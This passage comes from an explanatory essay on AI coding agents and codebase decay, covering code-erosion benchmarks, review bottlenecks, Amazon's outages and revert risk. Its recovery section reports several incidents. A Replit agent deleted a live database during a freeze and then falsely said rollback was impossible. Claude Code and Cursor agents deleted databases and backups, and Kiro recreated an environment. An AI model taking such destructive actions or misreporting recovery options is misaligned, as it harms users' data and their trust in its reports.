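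The other measure, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few overloaded functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. The researchers combine this with the function's length:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

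Suppose a program has one large function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and two small ones with complexity 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 5 × √25 = 25. Only the large function exceeds the complexity threshold of 10, so erosion is 200/250 = 0.80.

An agent now has to add a feature that needs 44 lines and four branches. If it puts them in the large function, that function grows to 144 lines with a complexity of 24, so its mass is 24 × √144 = 288. If it puts them in a new function, that function has a complexity of 5 and a mass of 5 × √44, or about 33.

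| Program | Mass above the threshold | Total mass | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 200 | 250 | 0.80 |
| Feature added to the large function | 288 | 338 | 0.85 |
| Feature in its own function | 200 | 283 | 0.71 |

The threshold can make the erosion score jump suddenly. A function with complexity 10 adds nothing to the numerator, but one more branch makes its entire mass count. Erosion also doesn't measure whether the code is correct. A long function that handles a dozen simple cases in turn may score badly and still be easy to read.

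### How the code changed

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7 per program, partly because the programs grew.

In one run, Opus 4.7 began with a `main()` function of 38 lines and complexity 13. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and complexity 92, and its mass had risen from 80 to about 1,425. The agent had replaced Python's standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code for seven options, repeating the same pair of branches for each one, although a shared function could have handled them all.

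Most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%. The density of rule violations rose by only 0.3%, so the agents' style in individual lines hardly changed. Sverre's parallel agents had also produced duplicates, but in this benchmark a single agent duplicated code even though it had access to everything it had written earlier.

To compare this with human work, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python repositories at up to 30 points in each one's history.

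| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Increase in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Increase in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The rates of increase are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds a whole set of features, while a commit may change one line, and the sampled commits may be months apart. The human sample contains only maintained projects, so it probably leaves out many that became too messy to continue. The researchers based some of the 137 rules on patterns they had seen in agents' code, which may raise the agents' scores. The standard prompt told the agents to solve the specification and added, "That is all you need to do," which gave them no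 reason to prioritize code quality.

The difference in the level of verbosity is harder to dismiss, since only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. One of the 18 was Hugging Face's transformers library, which has a separate implementation for each family of AI models, so a high score can come from how a project is organised and not only from neglect. A fairer comparison would give human programmers the same 36 problems.

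### Asking for cleaner code

The researchers also tried two prompts meant to improve quality. One listed habits to avoid, such as overlarge functions, unnecessary checks and deep nesting, and the other told the agent to plan before writing code. The list had the larger effect on quality:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
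| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

With this prompt, code from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had lower erosion than the average human repository, and GPT-5.5's code nearly matched it on verbosity. Agents can write much cleaner code than they do by default, at least by these two measures.

The prompts made the code cleaner from the start but did not slow its decline, which still averaged 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4, when given the list of habits to avoid, ended with cleaner code than it started with. The cleaner start is still worth having because, at 1.3 points per checkpoint, it would take about 21 checkpoints to cancel the 28-point reduction in GPT-5.5's erosion, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight.

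The two prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%, and with the list, GPT-5.5 solved 18 checkpoints instead of 29. Some of that drop may be chance because the numbers are small, but the result gives a team little reason to assume that cleaner code will also be more correct.

### Does messy code make the next task harder?

SlopCodeBench offers little evidence that eroded code makes an agent fail. The correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was only −0.018. Orlanski and colleagues tried eight other versions of the measure, with different thresholds and weights for length, and the strongest correlation was −0.136. The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with the pass rate, at −0.212. It also had a much stronger correlation with the next checkpoint's cost than erosion did (0.502 compared with 0.167). Large programs therefore cost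 more to extend, but how the complexity was spread among the functions made little difference.

Evidence from real projects suggests the opposite. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub repositories that adopted the Cursor code editor between January 2024 and March 2025, dating each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. It compared them with 1,380 repositories that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and a similar age and recent activity.

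Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed. For example, warnings from an automatic code checker might rise from 100 to 143 in a project with Cursor, but from 100 to 110 in similar projects without it. The first project would probably have reached about 110 without Cursor, so the estimated effect of Cursor is a 30% increase (143/110). The researchers' model makes this kind of prediction for every project and month, adjusting for factors such as the size of the code and the number of contributors.

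| Outcome after adopting Cursor | Estimated effect | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% | no |
| Lines added | +29% | yes |
| Warnings from the code checker | +30% | yes |
| Code complexity | +42% | yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | no |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. He and colleagues also found that projects added less code after warnings and complexity had increased. They conclude that the initial burst of work slowed later work.

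But the spike in new code could have other causes. Developers may have tried Cursor on a large task and then lost interest. A configuration file shows that somebody set up the editor, not how much anyone used it, and projects in the comparison group may have used other AI tools. The data also end in August 2025, before the release of most current models. Because the study doesn't record how many agents worked at once, it can't show whether parallel agents make the problem worse.

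### The same task on human and agent code

A more direct test is to give an agent the same task on code written by a person and on code written by an agent. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using a method called CodeThread. They started with existing benchmark tasks that ask for a bug fix or new feature in a real project. For each task, they deleted the bodies of the functions involved and had an agent write new ones. They kept a rewritten version only if it passed the project's existing tests and did not already solve the task. An agent then attempted the task once on the rewritten code and once on the original.

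Patel and colleagues ran four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on four benchmarks. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was on SWE-Bench Pro, where the success rate of GLM 4.7, an open model, fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. The paper calls this a drop of 13.1%, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative drop is 29%. Some of the other differences come from very few tasks. For example, GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on one benchmark was a difference of two tasks out of 16.

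In about 292 cases, only the attempt on human code succeeded, and in 162, only the attempt on agent code did. The researchers found that standard maintainability metrics, such as the complexity and length of the rewritten functions, did not predict which attempt would succeed in these cases. But when the agent had changed how the code handled errors or invalid input, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high.

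Suppose the online shop's original code stops with an error when an order has no delivery address, and an agent rewrites the function to use an empty address instead. No test covers a missing address, so both versions pass. The next task is to print delivery labels, and its tests check for an error when the address is missing. The agent's version fails these tests, even if it is shorter and simpler than the original.

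The researchers used an AI model as a judge, and it traced the failing test to changed error handling in about a fifth of the cases it examined. They haven't found the cause in most of the others.

### Messy code or broken behaviour

Agent code could be harder to build on because of the way it is written or because of faults it already contains. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once on the developers' code and once on code that contained their own earlier changes. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

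Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code. When the tests from earlier changes also had to pass, the success rate fell 14 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because at the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the rates differed by only 1.8 points, and in the other direction.

Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs by whether the agent's starting code already failed any of the earlier tests.

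| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The 1.9% is low partly because the scoring requires an agent that inherits a failure to repair it as well as complete its own task. The last column avoids this problem. Weighted by the number of pairs, code that already failed its tests accounts for about nine tenths of the 5.6-point loss. When the starting code passed, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

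In one case, an agent wrote a function to read a list of code changes from text, but the function removed the line endings, so it failed its tests. In the next task, the agent found this function and used the same faulty method. It solved that task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

Not all of these failures were regressions. In 28% of them, the agent had not produced a valid change for the preceding task, so a feature was missing. In another 26%, the tests used a name or a form of function call that the agent's code didn't have, which can be just a difference in naming. But agents did 4.4 points worse on the new task even when the inherited code ran and its only problem was wrong results.

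SWE-Maintain is good evidence that a few small changes do little harm if they leave the tests passing, but it doesn't show that this holds for hundreds of changes. The developers' typical change affected one file and 17 lines, so even the last task started from mostly human-written code. In SlopCodeBench, agents wrote the whole program. The loss on the new task in SWE-Maintain also grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

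A change can also pass its tests and still cause trouble later. In a scheduling library, developers prepared the code for Python 3 by defining a replacement for an old function once, for the whole file. An agent given the same task replaced the function only where the task required it. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. But code that the developers wrote later relied on their file-wide definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version. The agent's code was not especially complex, so a complexity score would probably not have revealed the problem.

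The two studies had different results for code that passes its tests. In CodeThread, Patel and colleagues used only agent code that passed, and agents still did worse on it. In SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues found no clear disadvantage. CodeThread used older models, which may explain part of the difference. Its agents had also rewritten the functions that the next task concerned, but that may not be the reason, because agents in SWE-Maintain tended to do better when their earlier change had touched the functions they needed next.

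In SlopCodeBench, CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, the usual complexity scores poorly predicted whether an agent would fail at the next task. The scores may still predict how hard the code is for people to understand, which none of the three experiments tested. If they do, that could also explain why He and colleagues found a slowdown, since people were working on those projects too.

### Tests that check nothing

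The agents in SWE-Maintain could not see the tests that their changes had failed. In most real projects, an agent can run the existing tests, and CI can block a change that breaks them. Pan and colleagues therefore advise teams to keep the tests from earlier tasks and rerun them all after every change. This would matter even more with parallel agents, because every agent that starts from a faulty version inherits the fault.

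The advice depends on tests that check behaviour, and agents often write those tests themselves. In *Nineteen Features, Zero Architecture*, the blogger fffej describes letting OpenAI's Codex extend a small library for 19 rounds. The library retries failed operations, for example after a lost connection. In each round, Codex chose a feature and wrote the code and its tests, and a script merged the result if the tests passed.

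By the end, the codebase had 14 times as much test code as product code. Line coverage, the share of lines the tests run, was 80%. The average function had fewer than three lines, but the central class's constructor had 13 parameters because the agent had attached every feature to that class. The erosion metric would probably miss this fault because it counts only functions with many branches.

One of the tests was meant to check a 25-millisecond time limit, but it only set the limit, ran an operation that did nothing and ended without checking any result. It would pass even if the limit had no effect, yet every line it ran counted as covered. fffej calls the experiment unfair because no real team would merge 19 features without a person looking at any of them.

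## Companies where changes arrive faster than people can review them

fffej thought no real team would merge 19 features without a person looking at them. But a company can end up doing something similar when its agents open more changes than its reviewers have time to read.

Suppose a team has five reviewers, and each spends four hours a day reviewing six changes, or 40 minutes per change. Together they can review 30 changes a day. If the team's agents open 50 a day, 20 are left over every day. The team can let them wait, spend less time on each change, or merge some of them unread.

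If the extra changes wait for review, 400 are in the queue after 20 working days. A change that joins the queue at that point waits more than 13 working days. By then its branch is badly out of date, so it is more likely to conflict with main. The queue also leads to duplicate code, because an agent that starts from main can't see a date formatter that is still waiting for review and may write another.

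If the reviewers get through all 50 changes in the same four hours, each reviews ten changes and has 24 minutes per change. That may be plenty for a two-line fix. With a larger change, a reviewer may check that the new code works but skip the search for an existing function that does the same job. More duplicated and unexplained code then reaches main with a reviewer's approval.

Merging the extra 20 changes unread each day keeps the queue short and leaves 40 minutes to review each of the others. But after 20 working days, main contains 400 changes that nobody has read, two fifths of everything the team merged. Every agent that starts from main builds on any faults in those changes. Agents can review them, as they did at Bun, but still nobody on the team knows the code.

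### A target of twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed, using company records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper doesn't name, shared the records but took no part in the analysis. The lead researcher, Hao He, also led the study of projects that adopted Cursor.

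The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He and colleagues again used difference-in-differences, this time on each developer's output before and after they began to use AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever its cause.

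The reviewers' total workload grew more than the 2.09 figure indicates, because the number of active developers had also grown. The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

Merging slowed at first, and at the worst point in 2025, one in ten merged pull requests took longer than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold fell in early 2026. For pull requests on which a person had written a review comment, it fell from a peak of about 114 hours to about 73, still above the 63 hours from before the increase. The company sped up mainly by sending fewer changes through careful human review. Near the end of the study, it began letting an automated system approve some changes.

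The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and about half were approved by a person without comment throughout. Over the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Combining the human shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the numbers involved, provided both refer to about the same months:

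| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person other than the author reviewed | 11 | 99 |

On this estimate, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody else reviewed grew ninefold. Some of those 99 may still have had a human reader, since a developer can read an agent's code before opening the pull request. The company's records also don't show whether a reviewer who approved a pull request without comment read every line or none of it.

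Reviewers do not seem to have treated the agents' work more casually than other changes. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as the others, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The decline in review therefore affected all kinds of changes, including those people still wrote themselves.

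### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

As human review declined, the merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which He et al. call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that revert an earlier change fell slightly. The researchers read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that the measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

A revert rate leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and faults that developers repair with a new change. If the online shop repairs its invoice code with a new change, its revert count stays at zero even though its invoices were wrong for a week. A company that usually repairs faults this way could have more of them every month and still report a flat revert rate. Developers may choose a repair because an agent can write one in minutes, or because so much later code depends on the faulty change that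 they can no longer remove it.

The researchers did not have the company's issue tracker, so they sorted pull requests by their titles and branch names. They then estimated how much each type had grown per developer by April 2026:

| Type of pull request | Growth per developer |
|---|---|
| All | 1.8 times |
| New features | 2.1 times |
| Maintenance, such as tests and clean-up | 1.9 times |
| Bug fixes | 2.6 times |
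| Reverts | 1.4 times |

Bug fixes grew much faster than reverts. Before the target, they were about one in seven pull requests, and these growth rates would raise that to about one in five. One would expect this if developers had more faults to deal with and repaired most of them, but also if agents made it easier to fix old bugs that nobody had found time for. Part of the increase may also come from AI tools writing pull request titles in a more regular form, which makes them easier to classify.

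He and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by checking what the same author did in the same repository over the next week. A bug fix followed an AI-labelled pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than it followed other pull requests. But a new feature also followed 4.8 points more often, so these authors seem to have been busier overall. The result was similar after two weeks.

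This check would miss a fault that a colleague fixed, or one that a customer reported a month later. It would also miss many semantic conflicts, since either of the two authors might write the fix. The evidence makes it unlikely that the company merged many changes so bad that developers removed them within days, but it can't show whether damage that takes longer to appear increased. To find out, the company would have to trace incidents and bug reports back to the changes that caused them, and record how often developers wanted to revert a change but couldn't.

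Some signs suggest that such damage would take time to appear. The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026, and the number of repositories doubled to over 1,000. AI raised output by an estimated 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Much of the extra code is therefore in young repositories, where few later changes depend on it yet. The study doesn't measure duplication or complexity, so it is unclear how much of the growth is sprawl.

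It also covers only one company, which had generous budgets, many new projects and managers who strongly supported AI. The researchers consider their productivity estimates an upper bound for other companies. The effect on reviewers could be milder elsewhere if output grows less, or worse if a company can't hire as many reviewers as this one did.

### Many more commits, a few more releases

A merged change must still be released before it reaches users. He's data didn't include the company's release records, but the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied this step among more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper from May 2026. They matched developers who used AI tools with similar ones who didn't, and compared how their output changed.

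| Outcome | Increase with all generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues report a 40% increase in commits from tools that only complete a line of code. The total increase was 140% with agents that work alongside a developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

By these figures, developers made more than twice as many commits per release as before (2.8/1.3 ≈ 2.2). Some of the increase may be harmless, since agents may save their work more often. But if each commit contains as much code as it used to, anyone who wants to understand a new release has twice as much to read.

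Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value of zero would mean that the two only work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

The standard formula with a constant elasticity shows how strong a limit 0.25 is. If *A* is the amount of AI work, *H* the amount of human work, and both have equal weight, then

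output = [(*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³)/2]^(−1/3)

Suppose AI work (*A*) and human work (*H*) both start at 1, so output is 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited AI work could not raise output above 1.26 without more human work. The equal weights are illustrative, and the measured increase in releases is slightly higher than this limit. But the example shows why adding agents may do little for a company that adds no review capacity.

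Review is only one of the human tasks that could cause the gap, since people also have to decide what to build, test it with users and prepare the release. The economists also looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. Faster review would not help much if few people wanted the additional software. Public GitHub projects also may not resemble a company with customers waiting for each feature.

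### Amazon's outages

Amazon sells coding agents and expects its own engineers to use them. It reportedly tightened its reviews of AI-assisted changes after a series of outages in late 2025 and early 2026. Much of the reporting relies on unnamed employees and internal documents, and Amazon disputes important parts of it.

One of these outages hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, in December 2025. Four people told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Amazon's agent Kiro make changes to a system, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire, Amazon confirmed a disruption in one region to Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon blamed engineers for setting the access permissions incorrectly and called this "user error, not AI error".

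These accounts are compatible, since an agent can delete a system only if somebody has given it permission. The newspaper's sources thought the problem was that engineers had let the agent act without a person intervening. Amazon also confirmed that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which adds a second person at that point.

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. During the worst, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon attributed an outage that month to "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

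The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* cites figures from other outlets' reports. Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March, and an internal review named its AI assistant Q as one of the main contributors. It lost 6.3 million orders in the outage on 5 March, and a change deployed without approval was one of the main factors. Amazon did not confirm any of these figures in its public statement.

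Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a weekly meeting on 10 March. The *Financial Times* saw a briefing note for the meeting by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the report and treats this sign-off rule as fact, but Amazon denies that the rule exists.

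| | News reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| AWS outages linked to AI tools | at least two | one, caused by user error; the other event was not at AWS |
| AI's part in the March outages | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were among the factors in a "trend of incidents" | one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | required for junior and mid-level engineers | not required |
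| The meeting on 10 March | a special "deep dive" that engineers had to attend | a routine weekly review |

Roytburg writes that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of the briefing note, and that somebody had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon may have wanted to hide the connection, or further investigation may not have supported it.

Amazon says the one incident that involved AI happened when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. In the same statement, Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting a user's mistake spread too far, even though the tool's advice led to that mistake. The incident shows the risk of outdated documentation, but it is not an example of unreviewed AI code causing an outage.

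The change reportedly made without approval on 5 March is more relevant to review capacity, but none of the reports attributes it to an agent. The public evidence doesn't establish that AI-written code broke Amazon's website or that a shortage of reviewers was to blame. Amazon cut about 16,000 corporate jobs in January but denies that job cuts led to more disruptions.

### The cost of a second reviewer

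Amazon also introduced stricter controls that applied whether or not an engineer had used AI, according to other reports. Treadwell told staff that the company would temporarily add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of its shop, The Indian Express reported. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that during a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, engineers had to document each change and get two people to review it.

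Amazon's denial may not contradict this. Amazon rejected reports of new approval requirements "for engineers working with AI tools", and a rule for all changes to critical systems would not fit that description. The denial does conflict with reports of the senior sign-off rule, because Amazon explicitly told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off.

A second reviewer may catch faults that the first one misses, but halves the number of changes a team can review. The team of five described earlier could still do 30 reviews a day, but these would cover only 15 changes. If 50 changes arrived each day, the queue would grow by 35 a day and reach 700 after 20 working days. Requiring senior sign-off could limit the team even more. If two of the five are senior and each can review six changes a day, the team can approve only 12 AI-assisted changes a day from its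 junior engineers. Amazon's reported rule applied only to its most critical systems and for 90 days, which would limit the delay.

Such rules also conflict with targets that reward engineers for opening more changes. In October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its engineers about these targets. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presents it as the joint view of senior engineers across the company. The memo calls counts of code changes, reviews and AI use "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, and warns that using them as targets could make code more complex. It also asserts that these counts have so far correlated well with the results Amazon wants.

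Such a correlation can hold for a while as a problem grows unnoticed. Uber found that engineers who used agents most opened 52% more pull requests than those who used them less, but Orosz noticed that Uber's account of the gain did not mention quality. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a merged pull request counted towards the target whether or not anyone had read it.

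## When a codebase becomes hard to recover

Four problems can make a codebase hard to recover, and each can occur without the others. The team may have no known-good version to restore. Later changes may depend on the faulty one, so nobody can revert it alone. Data, users or other companies' programs may already depend on the new code. And there may be no one who understands the system well enough to repair it.

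| | Known-good version | Reverting the change | Data and users | People who can explain the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's invoices | Monday evening's | breaks the voucher | customers have the wrong invoices | nobody, unless someone recorded the switch to cents |
| Cursor's browser in January | none among the latest 100 commits | not reported | no customers | nobody wrote it, though Lin knew the harness |
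| Carlini's compiler | late versions that passed CI | not reported | no customers | nobody wrote it, but it has a textbook design |
| Bun on the day of the merge | a Zig release two days old | takes one commit | no stable Rust release yet | the team, through the Zig code |
| Bun in September | the same Zig release | removes months of work | users of version 1.4 | the team |

The two rows for Bun differ only because people kept improving the new version. A codebase with no working version left may still be recoverable, since Cursor's agents repaired a badly broken repository.

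### No version to go back to

Git keeps old commits, so a team without a known-good version usually has a working one but doesn't know which it is. Developers normally find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible versions, much as Carlini's harness narrowed down the kernel's faulty files. With 1,000 commits, this takes about ten tests. But developers can only test a version that builds. If one version in 20 builds, finding a usable one near each halfway point takes about 20 attempts, so the search needs about 200 builds instead of ten. Broken versions also tend to come in long runs, and the search can't narrow the range any further within a run.

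A version that builds may still be faulty, and the tests may not reveal it. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Mario Zechner (2026), a developer and coach, writes that when a team realises it can't trust its codebase, it can't trust the tests either if its agents also wrote them, and has to try out the product by hand. In the shop, somebody would have to order a mug from each candidate version and read the invoice. Checking ten versions of a small shop would take a morning, but nobody could check a compiler this way.

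### When later changes depend on the faulty one

A team that knows which change is faulty can revert it cleanly only as long as no later change depends on it. Suppose each later change has a 2% chance of doing so, and these chances are independent. After *k* later changes, the probability that a clean revert is still possible is

P(clean revert) = 0.98^*k*

| Later changes | Chance of a clean revert | Time at 5 merges a day | Time at 50 merges a day |
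|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 2 days | 5 hours |
| 50 | 36% | 10 days | 1 day |
| 100 | 13% | 20 days | 2 days |
| 200 | under 2% | 40 days | 4 days |

The 2% is an assumption chosen for illustration. At 0.5%, the chance after 200 changes would be 37%, and at 5%, it would be 8% after only 50.

When a clean revert is no longer possible, the team also has to remove or adapt every change that depends directly or indirectly on the faulty one. If each change has a 2% chance of depending on each earlier one, the average number of these dependent changes is less than two after 50 merges but roughly 30 after 200.

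Real changes also differ in how much later work depends on them. Perhaps half are like a new button colour, which nothing ever depends on, and half are like the change to `price()`, with a 4% chance that any given later change depends on them. The average would still be 2%, but the chance of a clean revert after 200 later changes would be about 50%, because the button-like changes could always be removed. A change like the one to `price()` would have less than a 2% chance of a clean revert after only 100 later changes, which is worse than in the simple model.

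Changes that depend on a fault may also arrive in a burst, since an agent that adds a function often uses it in its next few commits. There is a little evidence on this from human-written code. *Evolutionary Conflict Checking* (2020) examined 850 commits from one project and found that 529 (62%) could be rebased, meaning applied to a different starting version. It found no strong sign that the other commits were clustered, which fits the independence assumption, at least for that project.

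Some changes can still be removed months later. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction*, a 2018 study, measured how long developers took to revert patches. For patches that fixed a tool's warnings, the median was 250 days. At five merges a day, 1,250 other changes would land in that time, and under the simple model the chance of a clean revert would be practically zero. These patches were probably of the button kind. The figures exclude patches that somebody wanted to revert but couldn't.

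Git doesn't track which changes depend on each other. It sometimes reports a conflict on a harmless revert because it compares a few of the surrounding lines as well as the changed ones. A message on the Git mailing list, archived at public-inbox, gives the example of a three-line file to which a developer added one line per commit. Only the last commit reverts cleanly. It is more dangerous when Git allows a harmful revert. Git would revert the shop's switch to cents without reporting a conflict, even though the voucher code depends on it, because that code is in a different file.

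Revert rates don't provide a better figure than 2%. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), developers reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones and OpenHands's 34% more often. As with the company that He and colleagues studied, a low rate may mean few mistakes or many changes that nobody can remove anymore.

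### Data, customers and published interfaces

Git can restore the shop's code but not the data that the code has written. From Monday, the shop's database stores new prices in cents, while older orders are still in euros. If the shop restored last week's code, that code would read a €20 mug sold on Tuesday as costing €2,000. Someone could convert the new orders back to euros if the database records when each order came in. Without those dates, an entry of 2000 could be a €20 mug or a €2,000 sofa.

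An agent with access to live data can also delete it. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, which sells an AI coding platform. He had declared a freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025), relying on his posts, reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent answered that a rollback would not work.

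The answer was wrong. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, rolled back and recovered his data, according to the blogger Vanlightly. Replit's rollback discards everything that happened after the chosen checkpoint, which matters little in an experiment. If the shop went back to Monday's database on Friday, it would lose four days of orders that customers had already paid for.

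Backups don't always survive either. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases according to a file that lists what exists. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, explains that the agent replaced the current file with an older one that listed his live course platform, then ran the command that deletes everything on the list. The command deleted both the database and its nightly snapshots. Amazon's cloud division found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

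Grigorev blames himself for relying on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had also rejected Claude's advice to keep two projects' infrastructure separate. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on his new laptop. At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, a Cursor agent deleted the live database and its backups with one request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

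Sprawl didn't cause any of these deletions, but they show that a complete code history helps little once the data is gone, and that a backup is only useful if the command that deletes the data can't also delete the backup.

A change can also be hard to undo when other companies' programs depend on it. If a delivery firm has adapted its software to read the shop's prices in cents, switching back to euros will break that software. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) counted potential breaking changes, which can stop programs that rely on the old version from working. It found them in 3.45% of 23,333 agent patches and 7.40% of 36,991 human ones. Despite the lower rate, a team that used agents to write more than about twice as many patches would still make more potential breaking changes in total.

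### Code that nobody can explain

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the classic account of why a program needs people who understand it, Peter Naur (1985) argues that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He uses "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which someone who has a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

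A programmer who has the theory can explain which part of the real world each piece of code deals with and why the code is the way it is. The programmer can also see how a requested feature resembles something the program already does. Naur thought no set of rules could capture this last ability, because people recognise such similarities the way they recognise faces or tunes. He concluded that documentation could never fully pass on the theory.

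One of his examples is a compiler that a second group of programmers wanted to extend to a larger language. They had the annotated code, a lot of written design discussion and personal advice from the original group. In several major cases they still proposed patches that ignored the compiler's structure, which the documentation discussed at length, and would have destroyed its simplicity. The original programmers spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other people later took over the extended compiler without the original programmers' advice. About ten years on, the old structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

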